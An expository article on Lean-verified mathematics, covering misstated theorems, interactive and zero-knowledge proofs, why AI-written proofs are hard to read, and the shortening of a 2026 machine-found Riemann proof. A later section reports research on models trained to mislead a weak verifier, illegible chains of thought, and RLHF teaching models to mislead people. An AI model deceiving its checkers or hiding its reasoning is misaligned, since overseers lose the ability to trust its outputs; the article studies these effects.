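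The Polish students who take Adam Mickiewicz University's *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* learn that a proof assistant can't guarantee one thing, which is that the statement means what the mathematician meant. Goldbach's conjecture, which resisted proof for centuries, shows how little it takes to go wrong. The conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A prime is a number p greater than 1 whose every divisor d satisfies

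d = 1 or d = p.

Suppose somebody formalizing Goldbach's conjecture types "d ≤ p" instead of "d = p" in the definition of a prime. A divisor of a positive number is never larger than the number, so every whole number from 2 upwards now counts as prime. The conjecture then has a one-line proof: an even number n greater than 2 is the sum of 2 and n − 2. The proof is correct, and every kernel would accept it, but it proves the wrong theorem, and the only way to discover that is to read the definition of a prime.

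Some errors in stating a theorem can be noticed because they make it impossible to prove. Xena gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. The dangerous errors are those that make a theorem easier to prove. They are also the most likely to survive when someone asks a machine to find a proof by any means, because the machine is more likely to succeed with an easier theorem.

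In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny (a pseudonym) builds seven small Lean files that all compile. One contains no trick, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one makes 1 a prime. Listing the axioms exposes two of the six tricks, and rerunning the kernel exposes a third. The other three pass every automatic check, and only a person who reads the statement and its definitions will notice them.

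For the Riemann hypothesis, this reading is short. Mathlib's statement, which Sutherland reproduces, is a single line of code about the zeta function (`riemannZeta`), which takes a complex number s = a + bi, whose real part is a, and returns another complex number. The line states that if zeta of s is 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians have always excluded. Without that exclusion the statement would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part isn't 1/2. The line also excludes 1 because zeta has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but every function in Lean has to return a value for every input.

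The rest depends on whether `riemannZeta` really is the zeta function. If it were a function that is never 0, the hypothesis would be trivially true. There are several reasons to trust the definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody tailored it to the proof. Their project used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been hard with a badly wrong definition. According to HeadTopics, Sutherland also tested whether the new theorem yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

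Testing equivalent statements is a good method because some of them need much simpler definitions. In 2002, Jeffrey Lagarias published a statement about the sum of a whole number's divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It doesn't use complex numbers or the zeta function, so there are far fewer places where a definition could be wrong.

Other statements are much harder to read. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions not in Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and in mid-November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked that those lines define the 26 exceptional groups correctly.

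Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that its statement of the theorem is right. If a definition described the wrong group, a real simple group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. This argument has some force, but a proof only rules out errors that would make the theorem false. If a definition covered too many groups, the theorem would be weaker but still provable.

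Sometimes the code that comes with a paper doesn't contain the main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 theorems. For about 38 of those theorems, the code doesn't state the main result. The code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main result.

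People may also disagree about the question itself. In September OpenAI announced a solution, with a formal proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Superinteressante reports that the logic is flawless but that mathematicians are discussing whether the theorem answers the original question. No kernel can settle that, because it depends on what the people who posed the problem wanted to know.

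Finally, a formal proof doesn't explain why the theorem is true. ENTER.CO reports that Daniel Litt wrote that the Riemann proof is "exceedingly likely to be correct" and that no human understands it yet. To rely on the theorem, people need to read only one line and the definitions behind it, which is very different from what they have to read to understand the theorem.

### How a weak listener can be convinced by a strong prover

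A computer running Lean has to check the whole proof. In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a checker can sometimes do far less work if it can ask random questions. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that has little computing time but can make random choices. The verifier should accept true claims and, whatever the prover does, almost never accept false ones.

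In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published an example that uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if one can turn the first into the second just by moving and relabelling the dots. Giving the relabelling proves that two graphs are isomorphic. Proving that they aren't is harder, because there are so many relabellings to rule out, about 2.7 × 10³² for graphs with only 30 dots.

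Suppose graph A is a hexagon and graph B is a pair of separate triangles. Both have six dots and six lines, and every dot has two lines. The prover claims that they are not isomorphic, and the verifier, whom we can imagine as unable to see this, tests the claim as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. The verifier relabels the dots of the chosen graph at random and shows the prover the result.
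3. The prover has to say which graph it came from.

If the graphs are different, a strong enough prover always answers correctly. Here it only has to see whether the dots form one ring or two. If the graphs were isomorphic, every relabelling of A would also be a relabelling of B, and would be equally likely whichever graph the verifier chose. The prover would then learn nothing about the coin, so even an infinitely intelligent one would be right only half the time on average.

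A prover making a false claim passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, and 30 rounds with probability less than one in a billion. The verifier can therefore become practically certain without comparing the graphs. The verifier's coin flips must stay secret, because a prover who could see them would always pass.

This works for much more than graphs. Even if some tautologies have no short written proof, a prover can convince a verifier of any tautology in a fairly short exchange. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found the method around 1990. It turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x and y" becomes xy. These two are enough to express "or" as well.

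If a formula has 100 variables and Q is the polynomial for its negation, the formula is a tautology exactly if Q is 0 for every choice of 0s and 1s. For example, the negation of "x or not x" becomes x(1 − x), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1. With 100 variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰ values of Q to add up, and the prover claims that the total is 0. Both parties do all the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime p larger than 2¹⁰⁰.

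1. The prover adds up Q over all the variables except the first and sends the result, a polynomial g in one variable.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) is the claimed total.
3. The verifier picks a random number r below p and asks the prover to show, in the same way, that the total is g(r) when the first variable is fixed at r.
4. After 100 rounds every variable has a fixed value, and the verifier calculates Q directly.

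If the claimed total is false, the prover must send a false g to pass the second step. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the false g and the true one almost certainly differ at a random r. The prover then has another false total to defend, and this repeats until the verifier's own calculation exposes the error. If no variable occurs more than 1,000 times in the formula, the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim is below 100 × 1,000/2¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10²⁵.

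Adi Shamir soon extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a prover can convince a quick verifier that the answer is yes, and PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. So if a machine can work out which player wins a perfectly played game of Hex on a huge board, it could convince a much weaker verifier of the answer, though the verifier still wouldn't know how to play well. AI researchers have borrowed this set-up to train models whose solutions a weaker model can check.

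### Proofs that need only a few spot checks

The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved in 1992, applies to written proofs, so no prover has to answer questions as in an interactive proof. A computer can rewrite any formal proof in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a few bits in random places, and the number of bits does not grow with the length of the proof. A correct proof always passes, and any supposed proof of a false statement fails at least half the time.

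Random checks can easily miss an error in an ordinary proof. If one of the 17,374,215 lines of the original Riemann proof had been wrong, someone who checked 20 lines at random would have had about a one in 870,000 chance of finding the error. If the theorem had been false and the proof had been in the special form, 20 random tests would have had less than a one in a million chance of missing the problem. Rewriting a proof in this form spreads any error over much of the text, so random tests are likely to find it.

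The PCP theorem doesn't remove the need to read the statement being proved, because the checker must still know exactly what that statement is. It also doesn't help anyone understand the proof, since a mathematician would learn even less from a few random bits of a rewritten proof than from a page of Alpöge's code.

### Being convinced without learning why

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff asked how much a verifier has to learn to be convinced. They defined a zero-knowledge proof as one from which the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

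Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's best-known example uses map colouring. Four colours are enough for any flat map, but only some maps can be coloured with three, and finding such a colouring can be very hard. Suppose a prover knows a three-colouring of a map with 100 borders and wants to prove this without revealing the colouring.

1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, for example so that everything red becomes blue, everything blue becomes green and everything green becomes red.
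2. The prover writes each region's new colour on a slip of paper and seals it in an envelope.
3. The verifier chooses a border at random and opens the envelopes of the two regions on either side.
4. If the two colours differ, the prover has passed, and they start again with a new swap and new envelopes.

If the prover doesn't have a valid colouring, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides or a slip that isn't one of the three colours. The verifier has at least a 1/100 chance of finding such a border in each round. The chance that the prover goes undetected for 2,000 rounds is therefore at most 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion.

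Yet in each round the verifier sees only two different colours chosen at random. The verifier could have written down a list of such pairs without the prover's help, so the list can't contain any information about the colouring. Nor can the verifier combine the slips from different rounds to work out the colouring, because the prover swaps the colours again each time. On a computer, encryption replaces the envelopes, and the secrecy then depends on nobody being able to break the encryption.

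Mathematical proofs can use the same protocol. If somebody supplies the proof, a computer can check the claim "Lean's kernel accepts some proof of this statement that fits in 62 gigabytes" quickly, relative to the size of the file. A mechanical procedure can translate any claim of this kind into a map that can be coloured with three colours exactly if the claim is true, and a person who has the proof can work out the colouring. The map would be enormous, but cryptographers have since found much more efficient methods.

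So Alpöge could in principle have convinced the world that the Riemann hypothesis is true while revealing nothing about the proof except a limit on its length. Mathematicians could then have relied on the theorem, but they would have had nothing from which to learn why it holds. He published every line instead, so the obstacle to understanding the proof is its form.

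## Why machine-written proofs are hard to read, and how they can be explained

Mathematicians complain that machine-written proofs are hard to interpret, dwell on trivial details and are "not written for humans", as Li, Zhou and colleagues report in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026). Their study and two others from the autumn of 2026 measure how proofs differ.

### How much repetition machines leave in

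*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares formal proofs written by AI with those in Mathlib, which people wrote, reviewed and polished. The largest AI collection was OpenAI's library of machine-written mathematics. Aryal compiled a random sample of 96 of its 524 projects, containing about 36,000 theorems.

An author who needs an intermediate claim several times can prove it once and then refer to it by name, or repeat its proof each time. If the claim has a 20-step proof and is needed three times, naming it saves two copies of the proof, or 40 steps, and by Aryal's formula adds four. If the claim is needed only once, naming it saves nothing.

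To measure how well an author uses such claims, Aryal first removes them by writing out their proofs in full wherever they occur. A program then looks for repeated pieces and names those worth naming. Suppose this shortens the written-out proof from 1,000 steps to 500. Halving a proof counts as one bit of compression. If the author's own useful claims would shorten it only to 800 steps, the author achieved log₂(1,000/800), or 0.32 bits, which is 32 per cent of the available compression. Aryal adds up the bits over a whole collection.

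Some proofs also use automation, such as a built-in procedure that settles arithmetic questions. These procedures generate long, repetitive passages that no author could tidy up, so Aryal also made a separate comparison of only the proofs that use no automation.

| Collection | Compression achieved, all proofs | Compression achieved, no automation | Proofs that are longer with their claims than without |
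| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| Sphere packing (AI) | 14% | 33% | 50% |

So the AI systems leave out claims that would shorten their proofs and include many that don't. But most proofs contain little repetition, so deleting the useless claims and adding the missing ones would shorten an average proof in OpenAI's library by only about 10 per cent, going by Aryal's averages. Alpöge's colleagues shortened the Riemann proof by more than 99 per cent, so most of that reduction probably came from other changes.

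A claim that saves no steps can still help a reader by marking a point that the argument has reached. OpenAI's proofs use nearly all of these claims exactly once, but Mathlib's proofs also use 74 per cent of their claims exactly once. OpenAI's proofs just have more intermediate claims, with 1.2 per 100 steps in the typical project, compared with 0.36 in the typical Mathlib project.

The measure also leaves out the most useful kind of compression. It counts two pieces as a repetition only if they are identical, whereas a mathematician's lemma is usually a general statement that covers many different cases. For example, the rule that norms of Gaussian integers multiply replaces a separate identity for every number of factors, and no search for identical passages would find it. Aryal says nobody has yet measured this kind of abstraction on a large scale.

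### Building from the ground up

Li and colleagues studied which earlier results a proof cites by having three AI models write their own proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, the model received the statement, Euclid's definitions and basic assumptions, and the earlier propositions, but not Euclid's proof. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole work three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

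Li and colleagues measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of results that both cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites four results, another cites five, and they share three, the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. The average overlap was 0.68 between two runs of Opus and 0.37 between Opus and Euclid. About 40 per cent of the citations in Opus's proofs are to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 per cent in Euclid's. The researchers call Opus's style "building from the ground up".

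Proposition 18 of Book V is an extreme case. It states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid argues by contradiction and cites three earlier propositions. The AI goes back to the definition of equal ratios and checks directly that the new ratios satisfy it, so the two proofs have no citations in common. Instructing GPT-6 Astra to prefer propositions that were already proved made almost no difference.

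This style may well be tiring to read. A reader remembers a familiar theorem as a single chunk, and a proof that goes back to the definitions makes the reader put that chunk together again. But the study didn't test any readers, and the proofs differ from Euclid's less in their reasoning than in their citations. About 68 per cent of Opus's proofs use the same argument as Euclid's and differ only in how detailed the citations are, while about 27 per cent use a different argument. The style doesn't always produce long proofs either. GPT-6 Astra's proofs average 375 words and Fable's average 702, compared with 314 in the standard English translation of Euclid.

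### How far apart two proofs are

A reader who already knows a similar argument has a head start on a machine's proof, so it would help to find the closest known one automatically. Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, tested 19 ways to measure the distance between proofs. The main test used formal proofs that no finite list contains every prime:

- Euclid multiplies all the primes on the list and adds 1. The smallest prime factor of the result can't be on the list, because it would then divide two consecutive numbers.
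- Christian Goldbach uses the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, of the form 2^(2ⁱ) + 1. No two of them share a prime factor, so together they have more prime factors than any finite list can hold.
- Hillel Furstenberg uses topology. He calls a set of whole numbers open if each member belongs to an arithmetic progression, endless in both directions, that lies inside the set. The numbers that are not multiples of a given prime then form an open set, and so do the numbers that are not multiples of any prime on a finite list. If the list were complete, only 1 and −1 would be left. But an open set with any members has infinitely many.

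Nikolaou also included a version of Euclid's proof reorganized around a lemma. Anyone would call it the same proof, but counting the edits needed to turn one formal text into another doesn't show this. By that method, similarity to Euclid's original, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51 for the reorganized version, 0.50 for Goldbach's proof and 0.51 for Furstenberg's. Comparing everything the proofs ultimately depend on gave 1.00, 0.43 and 0.33, the order Nikolaou expected. Dependency-based measures also did best in a second test, with 19 Lean proofs of three theorems.

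Nikolaou then ran the proofs as programs. Given a finite list of primes, each one produces a prime that is missing from it. For 2, 3, 5 and 7, Euclid's proof produces 211, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1, and Goldbach's produces 17. Furstenberg's also produces 211, and it gave the same result as Euclid's on all 1,024 lists that Nikolaou tried. So a proof that seems to be about topology can contain Euclid's construction. The match depends on a technical choice about how to run Furstenberg's proof, although Nikolaou chose the most natural option.

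An explanation could therefore present Furstenberg's proof as a new use of topology or as Euclid's argument in different terms, depending on which measure is used to find the most similar proof. Nobody has yet checked the measures against mathematicians' own judgements of similarity, which Nikolaou suggests doing next.

### What a correct proof can leave out

These studies measure what a proof contains, but a proof can also be hard to read because of what it leaves out. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, write that experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell", before they check any steps. A good argument shows which parts matter most, which are new or surprising, and which are routine. This helps readers see how it might apply to other problems. It also makes small mistakes less worrying, because someone who knows the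 plan can often repair a bad step.

A formal proof doesn't need any of this, because the kernel checks every step the same way. Klowden and Tao worry that an AI trained only to be formally correct could produce "odorless" proofs, which look well written and pass every check but give little insight. They point to the system AlphaProof, whose correct solutions to 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems contained many redundant or inexplicable steps.

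Lean code can also hide a hard step as easily as it can spell out an easy one. The identity for sums of two squares has this complete proof:

```
theorem two_squares (a b c d : Int) :
    (a^2 + b^2) * (c^2 + d^2) =
    (a*c - b*d)^2 + (a*d + b*c)^2 := by
  ring
```

The word `ring` calls a procedure that multiplies out both sides of an equation and compares them. The code looks much the same whether the calculation takes one line or a thousand.

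### Turning formal steps into sentences

The simplest way to explain such a proof is to have a program translate it, writing a sentence for each formal step. Farmer (2026), in *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, considers this relatively easy but expects the result to be just as focused on certification as the original. For the example above, the translation would be "Multiply out both sides; they are equal." It can't include the Gaussian integers because they aren't in the proof.

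Translation can also introduce mistakes, because Lean doesn't check the prose. Aryal describes a dispute about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which exists both as a paper and as Lean code. In October 2026, Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen argued that parts of the paper don't match the code. In one step, the paper needs an estimate with four extra derivatives, but the formal result it cites uses five. They did not claim that the paper's argument is wrong. But a reader who trusts the paper because of the Lean code may be trusting a step that Lean never checked.

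### Shortening a proof safely

One can improve a bad proof before translating it. A program proposes a change, such as deleting a step or merging two, and Lean checks whether the new version still proves the same statement. If it does and is shorter, the program keeps it and tries another change. The program can try changes that are unlikely to work, because a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

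Aryal lists several systems of this kind. ImProver (2024) rewrites proofs to improve a measure the user chooses. ProofOptimizer (2025) trains a model to simplify proofs and more than halves their length on competition problems. LeanPolish (2026) provides tens of thousands of small, checked edits that other systems can learn from.

However, the checker ensures only that the proof is correct, and the program improves only what it measures. If it measures the length of the source code, it will always choose `ring` over the proof about norms, which is longer but teaches more. Shortening is still very useful at the start, when much of a proof is left over from the search that found it, because it spares readers from having to understand unnecessary steps.

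### Drawing a plan of the lemmas

Another method starts from the proof's logical structure. Since Lean records which facts each step uses, a program can draw every claim as a dot, with an arrow to each claim that depends on it. It can then group closely connected claims into lemmas, so readers can learn what each group establishes before reading the details. Proof-Refactor (2026), another system on Aryal's list, reorganizes machine-written proofs into reusable lemmas.

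How much such a plan helps depends on whether the proof can be divided into fairly independent parts. If its parts all cite one another, there are few places to divide it. The citations in Euclid's *Elements* form a network with 1,889 links. In the AI versions by Li and colleagues, the same propositions have about 3,600 links with Opus and more than 4,900 with each of the other two models.

A plan also doesn't show which lemma matters, because the decisive idea and a dull inequality can have the same number of arrows. The plan might show where the effort went if it also recorded how many attempts each lemma took, but a finished proof doesn't contain that history. And regrouping existing claims can't produce a concept the proof never uses.

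### Explaining a proof to a particular reader

Farmer uses "autoexplanation" to mean automatically turning formal mathematics written for certification into formal mathematics written for communication. An explainer needs to know the surrounding mathematics and the intended audience as well as the proof. For example, "take norms" fully explains the two-squares identity, but only to someone who has studied the Gaussian integers.

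Farmer expects autoexplanation to be much harder than autoformalization, which seems right. Farmer also believes that it requires human creativity and intelligence, but there is less reason to accept this. An AI model that has read most of the literature knows the context of a theorem better than many specialists do, and it can ask readers what they know. It can also write ten explanations for ten audiences, which no human author has time to do. The weak point is checking whether any of these explanations worked.

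### Running a proof on examples

People often make sense of a theorem by trying it on numbers. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets readers do this with a whole proof. One example is the theorem that x² − 1 is never prime for a whole number x greater than 2. The proof factors x² − 1 into (x − 1)(x + 1). A reader who moves a slider to x = 5 sees the proof worked out for that number, with 24 = 4 × 6. At x = 2, the tool marks the steps that fail, because the first factor is 1 and x² − 1 is 3, which is prime.

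The tool takes an ordinary written proof as its input and works in four stages:

1. An AI model writes a Lean proof that follows the written one as closely as possible.
2. A second model links each part of the Lean proof to a sentence.
3. The tool works out which steps depend on which by comparing the facts available before and after each one.
4. Lean runs the proof on the reader's number, and the tool inserts the resulting values into the text.

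Sixteen computer science students tried it. Each spent 15 minutes studying a pair of related theorems with the tool and another 15 on a different pair with a written proof and the chatbot Gemini. Half the students used the tool first. The students then answered questions from memory, and the graders did not know for which theorems each student had used the tool.

An instructor compared the students' descriptions of the proofs in pairs and preferred those written after using the tool in 31 of 40 comparisons for one task and 36 of 40 for the other. On the remaining questions, answers averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the tool and 1.67 with the chatbot. But the students did no better with the tool at putting the shuffled steps of a proof in order. They placed 59 per cent correctly after using the tool and 64 per cent after using the chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

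These are large effects for such a small study, but it isn't clear that they come from the formal proof behind the tool. Each student looked at about 11 examples with the tool but sent the chatbot only about three questions, so they may have learned more because examples were quick to get. The instructor may also have preferred the tool users' answers partly because they had more formulas, which the tool had constantly shown the students. The theorems were short and about numbers, and nobody tested the students again later or asked them to prove anything new. The tool also makes mistakes. In the one proof for which Kambhamettu and colleagues report a count, it recovered 19 of 22 dependencies between steps.

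The same approach can work in research. In *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026) examined a difficult, human-written proof that certain disordered chains of quantum particles don't conduct heat normally. The proof constructs a sequence of transformations and shows that they succeed with at least a certain probability. The physicists carried out a version of the construction on chains of up to 32 particles. In the cases they could compare, it succeeded between a million and ten million times as often as the proof guarantees. Readers can't learn this from the proof alone, and the comparison shows them which of the proof's numbers to take seriously. Scardicchio and Sondhi suggest such "human friendly" tests for AI proofs too. The tests work only when a proof constructs something, and testing a few cases does little to explain why the construction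 always works.

### Training a model to be easy to check

All these methods work on a proof after a machine has written it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models to write clearly from the start. They borrowed the idea of a strong prover and a weak verifier from interactive proofs and applied it to school-level word problems.

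The verifier was a much smaller model that learned to judge whether a solution was right. The prover earned a reward when the verifier accepted its solution, which had to be correct when the prover played a helpful role and wrong when it played a misleading one. After each round the researchers retrained the verifier on the new solutions, including the misleading ones, so it became harder to fool. The helpful prover then had to write solutions in which a weak reader could see that each step was right.

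The researchers also asked people to judge solutions within a time limit. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the misleading ones. Solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer became harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes. However, the model trained to write checkable solutions gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained only for right answers.

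Later work suggests that a model's working can be separated from its explanation. Arun Jose found in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) that training for right answers often makes a model's private working unreadable while its final answers stay clear. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second one to rewrite its solutions so that they are easy to check. This avoids trading accuracy for clarity in a single model. People handle machine-written formal proofs in a similar way, using one system to find the proof and another to explain it.

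But these games train models to write text that is easy to check, and a reader of a Lean proof doesn't need to check anything. Training a model to explain would require rewarding it for what readers learn.

### How to tell whether an explanation worked

Lean can accept or reject a proof without human help, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts. There is no such program for checking whether an explanation helps someone understand a proof, so explanations have to be tested on readers. Each student in the *Explorable Proofs* study spent an hour comparing two ways of reading a proof. Testing a million explanations, each on one reader for an hour, would take 500 working years. Klowden and Tao make a similar point about heuristics and motivation, which are harder than proofs to check automatically and so harder to train for. Models also have less material to learn from, because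 mathematicians publish their successful proofs but seldom the failed attempts that led to them.

Readers' judgments of whether an explanation was clear can be misleading. Kambhamettu and colleagues mention an earlier project, e-Proofs, which used narration and highlighting to guide students through proofs. Students liked it, but their measured comprehension did not improve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested models trained on people's approval. The training made the models more convincing but not more accurate, and people accepted more of their wrong answers.

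If Lean has certified a proof, the theorem is true even if the explanation of the proof is wrong, which makes a bad explanation harder to notice. The explanation might stress the wrong step or offer a pleasant analogy that fails in the next case. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that the formal proof behind an explanation may give such mistakes undeserved credibility.

A better test is what readers can do afterwards, which fits Avigad's view of understanding as a set of abilities. One theorem from the study is that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. For n = 1, it is 25. The proof starts with the product of the outer two factors, p = n² + 3n. The product of the inner two is p + 2, so the expression equals p(p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1)².

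Readers could show that they understand this by working out what happens if the numbers go up in steps of two. The product of the inner two numbers is then p + 8 instead of p + 2, so one has to add 16 to get a square, and 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 is 11². They could also use the idea on a different problem, such as finding a number x for which x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) = 120. Pairing the factors again gives p(p + 2) = 120, so p can be 10, and x = 2 works. Writing the proof again with the page closed would be weaker evidence of understanding, because a good memory is enough for that.

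When asked how to generalize the theorem, one student who had used the tool answered that the constant to add changes with the spacing. A student who had used the chatbot thought that it was always 1. Each had received the median mark in their group. The students had similar results on the ordering puzzle, so if the researchers had used only that puzzle, they would have missed this difference in what the students could do with the proof and concluded that the tool made no difference.

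Developers could try to automate these tests by giving the explanation to a weaker AI model and counting how many new problems it can then solve. This would be fast enough for training and would reward teaching more directly than a verifier does. But the weaker model may start with more knowledge than a human reader, or learn from a text that no person could follow, and training would favour such texts if they scored well. Developers would have to keep testing the explanations on people, using problems that the explainer had never been given.

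Even that would measure only what readers can do soon after reading. Mathematicians hope for ideas that somebody will use years later in another field, which is too late to be used as feedback in a training run.

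## How the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was shortened and explained

Within days of Alpöge's release, his colleagues at Anthropic, outside mathematicians and amateurs began to shorten the Riemann proof and to write expositions that people could follow and take ideas from. By early December they had made the code far shorter and could explain the plan of the proof, but nobody had yet shown that they fully understood its hardest part.

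The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the primes are spread. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, and adding up these proportions gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x. For x = 10¹², the estimate is about 37,607,950,000 and the true count is 37,607,912,018, so the error is about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which here is a million. Each nontrivial zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the error, and the wave's height grows roughly like x^b, where b is the real part of the zero. If all these zeros have real part 1/2, as the hypothesis states, every wave grows roughly like √x. A single zero with real part 0.9 would eventually cause errors of about x^0.9.

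### The announcement

Alpöge worked on the proof with an internal version of Claude from October 6 to November 16, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). On November 20 he put a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of Lean on his website. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he didn't mention it on social media.

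In the note, Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work towards a promising combination of ideas, and that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He warned that his account of the parts Claude had worked out, which came from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He promised to do his best to understand the argument and write it up properly.

There was no paper, but Alpöge wrote that he had produced a written version of more than 250,000 pages that he considered too bad to publish. On November 23 he said on X that the claim had been a joke, and apologized, Techno-Science reports. According to HeadTopics, he explained that he finds enormous numbers very funny. The page count is therefore not evidence of how complicated the proof is, but it had already spread, and MeteoWeb still presented it as fact in December.

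The same day, hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Understanding AI reported about a week later that mathematicians were still working through it. They could read Masullo's proof, which they couldn't do with Alpöge's, but only Alpöge's was known to be right.

### Two ways to shorten the code

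A community project called rh-trim first tried using a program to trace everything the final theorem depends on and delete the rest. The attempt took 38 hours and removed only about 8 per cent of the code. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the trimmed version never compiled.

Deleting unused steps achieves so little because the final theorem usually depends on the wasteful steps too. For example, a proof might get from A to D through B and C, although D follows directly from A. The program keeps B and C because the proof uses them. The rh-trim project also found that the final argument makes up only 6.6 per cent of the proof. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including a lot of established theory that Mathlib lacks.

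Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, and several colleagues had Claude rewrite the proof instead. On November 25 they released a compact version of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Sernau outlined the method but said he couldn't describe it in detail. They replaced defined terms with their definitions, which turned a proof spread over some 175,000 files into one long, flat argument. Then they looked for parts to simplify and organized the result back into definitions and lemmas.

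This works because some waste is visible only when several files are read together. For example, one file might prove a fact about all polynomials, and another might use that fact only for x² − 1. Neither file looks wasteful alone, since the general fact is used and the second file is short. Reading them together shows that it would be easier to factor x² − 1 directly and drop the general fact.

Some parts needed new arguments. The new version avoids a long detour in the original proof connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a 19th-century question about certain number systems. If rh-trim's 6.6 per cent refers to lines, the original's final argument had about 1.15 million lines, fifteen times as many as the whole compact version, including background. The rewriting must then have shortened the argument itself as well as the theory behind it.

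The rewritten proof is also easier to work with. ITHome reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new version takes an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core computer if Mathlib is already installed. Only one of the original files contained comments, whereas the readable version has extensive documentation and a guide to navigating it. Alpöge had released his code without a licence, but anyone may use, change and share the new versions.

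Claude wrote all the new code and documentation, while Sernau and his colleagues gave directions and advice. Several independent checkers accepted the result. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished his own computer checks of the compact version on November 26. But when it came out, no mathematician had read it from beginning to end.

At least one outsider was on course for an even shorter version. In an online comment quoted by ITHome, a developer who goes by jychang wrote that by the time Anthropic's version appeared, they had used a $100 ChatGPT plan to finish about 70 per cent of a proof in 35,000 lines. At that rate, the whole proof would have been about 50,000 lines.

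### The idea of the proof

Rubinstein has set out the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of its central ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large, and to use the tension between these two properties to learn about primes.

A simple version of an argument Pafnuty Chebyshev made in the 1850s illustrates this tension. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20. The formula is 20!/(10! × 10!), and the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19 each divide the top but not the bottom, so their product, 46,189, divides the result. A positive whole number is at least as large as any of its divisors, so 46,189 can't be more than 184,756. In general, there are fewer than 4ᵐ ways to choose m things from 2m, so the product of the primes between m and 2m is below 4ᵐ, which limits how many of these primes there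 can be.

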